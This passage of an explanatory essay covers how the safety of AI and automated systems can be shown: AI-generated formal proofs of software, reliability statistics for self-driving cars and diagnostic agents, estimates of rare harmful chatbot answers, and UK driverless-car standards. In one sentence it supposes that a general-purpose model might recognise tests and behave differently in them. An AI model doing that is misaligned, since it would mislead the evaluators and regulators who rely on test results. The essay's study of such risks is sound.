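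Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partner Theorem had the AI model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to try to make it crash. A proof can cover every possible input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests for all inputs under 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

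OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, which would have been impractical for human engineers to write. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of these bugs, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overrun the program's memory.

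Claude proved that each test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This does not show that the program's output is correct, so a library that decoded every photograph as a black rectangle could pass. For zlib, the data compression code in the Linux kernel, OpenNET reports a more ambitious proof that the code conforms to its published standard. The 239 no-crash proofs also apply only to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, a relatively simple design. Most servers and many laptops use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers an x86 program from start to finish as it runs under Linux.

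In November Google DeepMind followed with a proof about code from the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents proved security properties including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a checker accepted line by line. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify what "secure" means and how the processor behaves. A mistake in those lines, which make up 0.4 percent of the total, could make the rest worthless. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

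All three teams worked on compiled code, which left them with less to trust. An engineer who proves something about source code must also trust the compiler that translates it, and compilers have many bugs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes this approach but thinks it solves a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and the operating system may also be wrong. Even seL4 turned out to have bugs, despite years of scrutiny. Keles would like people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

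Keles also compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, whose job engineers can define exactly, while a user interface is like the seat, for which no formula exists. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, likewise find in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifying and modelling become the bottleneck. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a software package into formal mathematics and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They write that the bugs were real, but that such a run does not establish that the code is correct.

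These are proofs by AI systems about ordinary software. None of them concerns the behaviour of an AI system.

### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme called Safeguarded AI to put the ideas of Dalrymple and colleagues into practice. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for quantitative guarantees of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. One group of teams would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, another would develop the machine learning, and a third would apply the results.

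The machine learning part did not last. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped choosing a team for the next phase because commercial AI models were improving so quickly that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway. The software proofs of autumn 2026 support this forecast, at least for code.

Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, that the 2024 version aimed to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA now funds an open-source toolkit for large groups of AI agents to produce formally verified work, and hopes it will be used for tasks such as balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials. The toolkit may make it much easier to write and check a model of a grid, but someone will still have to find out whether the model matches the grid.

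### What cheaper proof leaves unsolved

Critics of guaranteed safe AI used to object that nobody had demonstrated it. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues themselves conceded that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialised work. AI has since largely removed that objection for software, but faster proving doesn't resolve the other objections, which concern the world model and the specification.

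The critics' main point about world models is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of rules from which anyone could calculate what will happen. Defenders reply that physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter. This is probably true but of little practical help, because nobody can calculate from those laws how a tyre grips a wet road. Engineers have to measure the grip instead.

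A better reply is that a model can be right without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate if the real figure is 20, and that may be all a safety proof needs. The braking rate in the stopping example works the same way, since the proof still holds if the real brakes are better than the model's. The drawback is that the model has to be cautious, and much more so when less is known. One defender proposes to show that a virus cannot infect people by checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. The defender acknowledges that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. It would also miss other dangers, such as a piece of DNA that codes for a toxin.

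Dalrymple and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, and can adjust it along the way, so an attack can succeed without the model a safety proof requires, which must include every way things could go wrong.

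Specifications raise a similar problem. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The proof would need a model of every database the program might reach, including undiscovered bugs. Critics conclude that it is much easier to prove that a system is secure against outside attack than to prove that it won't cause harm outside itself. This seems right, and the second proof is the important one for a capable AI agent with internet access.

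Defenders answer that engineers should choose specifications they can write. For example, a biosafety board can list permitted DNA sequences, and engineers can prove that a synthesis machine makes nothing else, without anyone having to define which sequences are harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. These are sensible projects, and they become more attractive as proofs get easier to produce. They still depend on the physical device, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware. In the DNA example, the biosafety board also still has to make the difficult judgement about which sequences to permit.

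The critics have good reason to complain that advocates use closed, well-understood systems to show that the programme is feasible, but general-purpose AI to show that it is important. Some defenders accept much of this. They do not expect to guarantee that a chatbot is safe, because natural language is too open. They recommend the method for power grids, supply chains and other areas that science already describes well.

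Formal proof can cover part of driving. Engineers can model brakes well but not pedestrians, so they can prove the stopping rule correct but have to measure how often the camera misses someone. Proof can cover little of medicine. Dalrymple and colleagues include a diagnostic agent among their examples, and the world model they propose for it is "a model of the human body", including physiology, disease and the patient's surroundings. Nobody has such a model in a form that a verifier could use. A hospital will have to run the agent on real scans to measure how often it misses a tumour.

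## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

Suppose the hospital tests its diagnostic agent on 300 scans that each contain a tumour, and the agent finds all 300. An agent that misses one tumour in 20 would almost never find them all, but one that misses one in 1,000 would find them all about three times in four. A test with no misses is therefore strong evidence against a high failure rate but only weak evidence against a low one.

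### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly ask for 95 percent confidence, which means that a system with a failure rate of p or more would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean record. They therefore need an n for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so

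n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 300 clean scans support a miss rate of at most 1 percent, and the hospital would need 3,000 to support a rate of at most one in 1,000. The probability that the agent is good enough also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3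 million miles.

Aviation has a much stricter target for critical equipment, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, testing a system against that target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with a single copy. The target is not excessive, because even a system that meets it could cause an accident in a large fleet. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate a roughly 10 percent chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That figure covers only one critical system per aircraft, and each aircraft has many.

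They also give another argument for this limit. If an observer knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to expect, with even odds, another billion. Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

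### Failures, and comparisons with people

The rule of three requires a record with no deaths, which even a good system may not achieve. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause an average of three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would fail the test 95 percent of the time. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 and the fleet needs 435 million miles to pass. After two deaths it needs about 578 million.

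It takes far more driving to show that a fleet is better than people by a stated amount. If h is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the number of miles is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. The 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of showing that the fleet is safer if it really is that much better. Without this term, the chance would be 50 percent. For a fleet 20 percent safer than people, the formula gives about 11 billion miles. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, smaller improvements take far more miles to demonstrate. A 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the hundred cars.

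Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need less driving:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Clean miles to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure that rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20 percent improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

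A large fleet can reach the figures in the last two columns. But a low crash rate does not establish a low death rate, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed. The figures are also somewhat low, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as an exact number, even though many crashes go unreported and the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

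### Counting what engineers already know

These calculations leave out everything the developer has learned about the car before it goes on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to include that knowledge without overstating it. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as results come in. But nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and when failures are very rare the result depends heavily on them.

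Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only three numbers from the assessor. The first is an engineering goal, such as making the car 100 times safer than human drivers. The second is the assessor's confidence, before any road test, that the car meets this goal, say 90 percent. The third is the lowest death rate any car could achieve, since tyres burst and engines fail. Zhao and colleagues put this at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Infinitely many sets of starting probabilities fit these numbers, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence.

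If the assessor wants to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, and nobody dies in the test, the worst case contains two possible cars. With 90 percent probability, the car only just meets the engineering goal, and with 10 percent probability it is slightly worse than a human driver. A much worse car would probably have killed someone during the test, so the clean record would count more strongly against it. The starting odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the good car. Confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean record has to be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely for the good car as for the bad one. It reaches that ratio at 69 million miles, where the good car has about a 99 percent chance of a clean record and the bad car about 47 percent.

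The assessor needs about 200 million fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With a starting confidence of only 10 percent, the method requires 476 million miles, and at about 50 percent the two approaches require nearly the same number.

Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the starting belief, and an assessor who began at 95 percent would not need to test the car at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on the record of similar systems and on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as the monitor that applies the stopping rule. Such a record is hard to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give the required 90 percent.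 But "success" means a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and confirming that for just one of the eight would take 27.5 billion clean miles by the rule of three.

A single death also raises the requirement sharply, from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by Zhao and colleagues' formula. The worst case is now one in which the good car is nearly perfect. Such a car almost never kills anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car being tested is the bad one. An assessor who finds this too strict can supply more evidence about how good the good car is likely to be.

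### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All these figures assume that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. The hospital's 300 scans are therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform at a clinic with a different scanner and younger patients. The assumption would also fail if a general-purpose model recognised tests and behaved differently in them.

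The trials must also be independent for the formula to hold. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so one snowfall can trigger the same fault in hundreds of them at once. A million miles on one motorway are much weaker evidence than a million miles on varied roads, but the formula counts them equally. Zhao and colleagues also assume independence, and list this among the problems they still have to fix.

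Another assumption is that the system stays the same, which few learned systems do. Strictly speaking, every update resets the count of clean miles to zero. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence an assessor can keep. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further testing. At 99 percent certainty, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, more than A did, because even a perfect record for A does not reduce the assessor's 20 percent doubt that B is worse. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

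Developers may prefer to extrapolate from the trend, since the failure rate should fall as they find and fix faults. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent over a series of fixes. Their extrapolation implied that the program would be good enough for a flight controller once its programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

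A falling trend doesn't guarantee that the latest version is safe either, since a bad fix can make a system much worse. Zhao and colleagues apply this warning to disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from a self-driving car. The numbers companies report tend to fall, but they also depend on how much drivers trust the car, since nervous drivers take over unnecessarily and trusting ones fail to take over when they should. Drivers probably pay less attention as the car improves, so the count can fall partly because they miss more dangers.

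Finally, the formulas assume that nobody is searching for failures. Suppose one request in 10 million makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. A developer who tries 30 million typical requests will probably find such a failure, and finding none would be good evidence that ordinary users will rarely see one. But attackers don't send typical requests, and once someone finds a request that works and posts it online, everyone who copies it may succeed nearly every time.

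### Simulation and staged emergencies

Developers can test a system over far more miles in simulation than on real roads. By 2020, Waymo, Google's sister company, had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on real roads. Simulators can also use a statistical method called importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common than they really are and then corrects for the difference. If reckless overtaking is made 1,000 times as frequent, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash, so the estimate is still right on average.

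*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator of this kind and reports that it speeds up estimates of crash rates by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. In about 6,000 simulated runs, the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. In one crash that few engineers would have thought to stage, a car cut in sharply, and the Autoware car braked to a halt and then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it.

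This is convincing evidence that the planner was unsafe. A good result would have been much weaker evidence that it was safe, because Sun and colleagues gave the planner perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. The simulated traffic must also match real traffic, including the rare events that matter most and have the least data. If there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator leaves out some deadly hazard, another billion simulated miles will not reduce that chance. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed 20 years of progress and came to a similar view. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about whether the test set-up was faithful and whether the program that checked the results was correct.

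Hand-picked hard cases help find faults, but they do not give a failure rate. If a car passes 95 of 100 staged emergencies, its developers have five faults to fix. They cannot turn that score into deaths per mile unless they know how often each emergency happens on the road.

Testing can go faster in medicine, because a hospital can run an agent through years of archived scans in days. Butler and Finelli show that a standard that would take more than a million years to test for a flight controller with ten inputs a second would take about 1.3 years for a system with one input a day, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. But someone has to label every scan with the right answer, and labelling is expensive, as it is in driving. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…* that a direct test of a car's camera system would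 need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Even at the German minimum wage, the labels would cost about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

### Two detectors instead of one

Engineers often try to avoid this much testing by using redundancy. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, each of which misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and a pedestrian is in danger only if both detectors miss them. If the detectors' errors are independent, that happens once in 100 million cases. Testers could then check each detector on tens of thousands of cases instead of checking the pair on 300 million.

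When two detectors' errors are correlated, Gottschalk and colleagues approximate the chance that both fail as ρp + p², where p is the failure rate of each detector and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 if they always fail together. If each detector fails once in 10,000 cases, a correlation of 0.01 makes the pair fail about once in a million, 100 times as often as if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.6, the pair fails about once in 17,000 cases, so adding the second detector reduces the risk by less than half.

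They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects. With ordinary training, the lowest correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.58 for letters and about 0.65 for objects, even when the networks had different designs and learned from different images. Special training could remove the correlation, but it also made the networks less accurate. These were toy networks that shared one kind of input, and a camera paired with radar may well do better. Someone would have to measure how much better, though, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

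Conventional software has the same problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, were run on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers never influence each other, because some inputs are harder to handle than others, and an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail.

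Testing can also miss such shared failures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million. Testers could run them for a century and would probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 1,000.

### Rare answers from language models

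A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer to the same request another time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without using tricks to get past their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would happen about once a day in a system that receives a million requests a day.

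Measuring such rates by asking repeatedly would be slow, so Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version and collect its answers. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. With 500 answers they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The rule of three would require 30,000 clean answers at that level, but it would give a 95 percent limit, which is a stronger result than an estimate.

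The method requires access to the model's internals and an automatic judge that can recognise harm. The unsafe version must also fail in the same ways as the original, because the sample will contain few harmful answers of any kind that the unsafe version rarely gives. The result applies only to the exact wording of the prompt tested. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

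In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how likely a harmful answer is for the worst of many untested requests. They measure the probability p of a harmful answer to each test request and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it, which lets them use a few hundred requests to forecast the worst of tens of thousands.

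They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 percent of the time, which is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a problem is likely to appear after release. But it was too low 34 percent of the time, so a regulator could not treat it as an upper limit on the risk. The forecasts also assume that real requests resemble the test requests and that attackers do not learn from their failures, although real attackers do.

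If no feasible test can show that a system meets a requirement, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) see three options. The authorities can keep the system out of use, allow it with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, or openly set a less demanding requirement, which is a political decision about acceptable risk. A less demanding requirement may be reasonable where people already do the job badly. In 1993 they gave the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the danger to patients.

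## How is an acceptable level of risk set, and should people be the benchmark?

A regulator that replaces an untestable requirement with an easier one has to decide how much risk people should accept. It can set an absolute limit, such as a maximum chance of death per year, or a relative limit, under which a new system must be at least as safe as whatever it replaces. Aviation and nuclear power rely mainly on absolute limits. The debate over driverless cars is mostly about relative limits, and about which drivers the cars should have to match.

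### Limits in numbers

Aviation has an absolute limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for each type of failure that could destroy an airliner, but regulators derived it from the record of existing aircraft. According to the certification guidance, past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of such accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed, as an arbitrary round number, that an airliner has 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

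Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets two thresholds for the annual risk that someone living near a nuclear site will die from an accident there. It expects any new plant to keep this risk below 1 in 10,000. Once the risk is below 1 in a million, inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements. Between the two thresholds, they expect the operator to show that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

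About 1,600 people die on British roads each year, or roughly one in 40,000 of the population. If the nuclear thresholds applied to roads, ordinary driving would fall in the middle band, at about 25 times the level below which inspectors are no longer concerned. People evidently tolerate more risk from cars than from reactors, perhaps because driving is familiar and they benefit from it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

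The rule for the middle band comes from a 1949 English court case about a miner killed in a tunnel collapse. The court held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to it. An employer must therefore still take a measure whose burden slightly outweighs its benefit.

Suppose an extra sensor costs £200 per car, and fitting it to 50,000 cars would prevent four deaths over the cars' lifetimes. That is £2.5 million per death prevented. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the cost exceeds the benefit by a quarter, which is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the developer should fit the sensor. If the sensor cost £20,000 per car, the cost would be £250 million per death prevented, and the developer could reasonably refuse.

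This rule still applies after a system has met its limit. Under a relative limit alone, a fleet that has just matched human drivers could stop improving, but this rule would still require the £200 sensor. But meeting the rule doesn't make the remaining risk tolerable. If a machine is very dangerous and nobody knows an affordable way to make it safer, its risk is already as low as reasonably practicable. That is why the nuclear regulator also has an upper limit.

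### Which human?

The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advise on law reform, offered three benchmarks when they consulted on driverless cars. The cars could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. They listed these from most to least safe. Of 89 respondents, 22 chose the careful driver, five the driver without a fault accident, and 24 the average driver. The other 38 wanted a modified version or something else.

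The average driver's death rate includes deaths caused by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose such people do 5 percent of the driving and cause 40 percent of the deaths. Everyone else then causes 60 percent of the deaths over 95 percent of the miles, which is about 63 percent of the average rate per mile. A fleet 10 percent safer than the average driver would kill over 40 percent more people per mile than sober and attentive drivers do.

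The few supporters of a benchmark based on fault liked it because it is easier to quantify. But a car can be in many crashes without legally causing any of them. If it brakes hard for no good reason, the driver who hits it from behind will often get the blame. A careful driver also allows for other people's mistakes.

Regulators could also compare the car with an expert driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Dutch vehicle authority is considering this for automated lane-keeping systems, and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Participants in the department's workshops liked the idea of using the advanced driving test.

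The comparison also depends on the vehicle and the road. Respondents told the Law Commissions that an automated bus should have to match other buses, which are much safer than cars, and that automated driving on motorways should be compared with human driving on motorways. Insurers wanted automated vehicles compared with a new car that has the best available driver assistance. If regulators accept that, the standard will rise as ordinary cars improve.

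A hospital faces the same choice. Suppose its diagnostic agent misses 8 tumours in 100, while its average radiologist misses 10 and its best misses 5. The agent would meet a benchmark set by the average radiologist but not one set by the best. At a clinic with no radiologist on duty at night, the relevant comparison may be with leaving the scan unread until morning, so even an agent worse than the average radiologist could help.

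### Britain chooses the careful driver

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car drives itself "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". The transport secretary must make this standard more specific in a *Statement of safety principles*. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

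A fleet can meet one of these aims without meeting the other, because total harm depends on how far the cars drive as well as how safely. A fleet that was 10 percent safer per mile but caused 15 percent more driving would increase total harm by 3.5 percent. Extra driving is a realistic concern for robotaxis, which travel empty between passengers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a finding that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 percent more time driving around empty than Uber's and Lyft's.

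Before the act, the previous government proposed the "careful and competent" driver as the benchmark in its plans for self-driving vehicles, and 56 percent of respondents supported it while 39 percent opposed it. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions. Many asked what "careful and competent" meant. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) notes that it is already the legal benchmark for judging human driving. However, courts apply it to particular incidents and have never had to turn it into a crash rate.

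In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft with ten principles and made the careful and competent driver the minimum standard. Most describe behaviour, such as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. Others require the car to operate only within its design limits and to improve road safety for everyone. Under the last principle, any comparison should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in similar places and circumstances. This partly clarifies what "careful and competent" means by excluding the worst driving.

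The department gives several reasons for not setting a higher standard. The current one is already above the average driver, and nobody has defined a higher one that regulators could measure. A higher standard would probably delay the cars and any safety benefits they bring. It would also make Britain's standard inconsistent with a UN regulation on automated driving, then in draft, which uses the same human benchmark.

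Some respondents wanted a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against this because British trials will be too small for some years to produce statistically significant results. Different roads have different crash rates, official statistics miss some collisions, and some police forces have had trouble recording them. The cars' crash rate would also be known too late to inform a decision made before they go into service.

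These are good reasons not to demand a number before release, but weaker reasons for having none later, when a large fleet will produce the missing data. In 2022 the Law Commissions recommended a measurable standard because they expected it to be used mainly after release, when a regulator could use it to reassure the public or take cars off the road. The act requires the transport secretary to report every year on how the fleet performs, but without a figure it will be hard to say how bad a year must be to justify action.

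The department also assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. This inference works fairly well for people, because an examiner who watches someone drive for 40 minutes already knows a great deal about human beings, including that a person who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will stop for one in a blue coat. Nobody knows as much about a learned system, which may drive very well throughout the test and then fail in a situation a person would find easy.

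The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). ITS UK, an industry body, supports the draft as "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The motor trade's professional institute complains that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who will repair and recalibrate the cars (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). MPs debated the subject on 25 November, and a minister confirmed that monitoring would continue once the cars were on the road, but the principles were still a draft. Lightwood (2025) expected the whole act to be in force in the second half of 2027, in a written answer to Parliament titled *Driverless Vehicles*.

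### The cost of waiting

The best-known argument for a modest bar comes from Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*. They modelled two policies for the United States. One allows consumers to have automated cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer. The model covers 500 scenarios, which differ in when the cars arrive, how quickly they improve and how quickly people adopt them (RAND, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*).

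Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than releasing them later in nearly all scenarios in the short term, and in every scenario in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

Most of the savings on that scale must come from later improvement, because the initial 10 percent is too small to account for them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in one year. If cars that were 10 percent safer did all the driving, they would prevent about 3,500 of these deaths a year, or about 106,000 over 30 years, but at first they would do only a small part of it. Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster if they are on the road sooner, because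 developers learn from the experience.

That is plausible, but developers can also learn from simulation and from test cars with a safety driver on board. If they learn only slightly faster from a public release, far fewer lives are lost by waiting. Releasing a mediocre fleet early could also delay better cars if it causes a backlash against every developer.

Comparing automated cars with the average driver also assumes that the people who switch to them are average drivers. If the first buyers are cautious drivers in late middle age, a car 10 percent safer than the average driver may still be less safe than they are. The safety gain would be much larger if the first to switch were people who would otherwise drive drunk.

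The argument has also changed since 2017, because Waymo's cars already crash much less often than human drivers. A second company whose cars were only 10 percent safer than people would save lives if it replaced human drivers, but it might cause more deaths if it took passengers from Waymo. The case for accepting cars that are only slightly safer than people is strongest where no safer automated service exists.

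### What the public asks for

Matching human safety is not enough for many people. In evidence to the Law Commissions, the research project Driverless Futures? cited early studies in which a sizeable share of the public wanted driverless cars to be at least 100 times safer than ordinary cars, a level comparable to trains and planes. The commissions explain that people more readily accept risks that are familiar, voluntary or bring a clear benefit. For pedestrians, the risk from robotaxis is unfamiliar and involuntary, and brings no clear benefit.

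The government's research found less resistance. The Department for Transport held six workshops in three places and reports moderate support for the careful and competent benchmark. Support grew when participants understood that the benchmark was higher than the average. The department also cites a survey by DG Cities, a consultancy, which found that a standard higher than that of a careful driver could significantly increase public support, though safety was not a priority for many respondents.

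Public demand for a higher safety bar doesn't by itself show that the bar is right. If a city banned driverless cars that were twice as safe as its human drivers because voters wanted them to be 100 times safer, it would be accepting more deaths. But the objection to imposed risk still deserves weight. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, haven't chosen to take the risk of a driverless car, so it seems fair to ask for stronger evidence on their behalf.

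### What an average can hide

An average says nothing about who gets hurt. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists a year. Automated cars replace them all, and the next year's deaths are as follows:

| | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 20 | −67 percent |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 40 | 50 | +25 percent |
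| Total | 100 | 70 | −30 percent |

The fleet easily passes a test based on total deaths, but people outside the cars, who benefit least from the new technology, are in more danger than before.

A regulator might not notice the increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. If their underlying risk hadn't changed, chance alone would produce 50 or more deaths in about one year in 14, so a single year's figures would not prove that anything was wrong. A total of 70 or fewer deaths across all groups would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 years if the true average were still 100. The overall improvement would therefore be statistically convincing well before the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, so a regulator who wants to protect a small group has to look for such harm deliberately.

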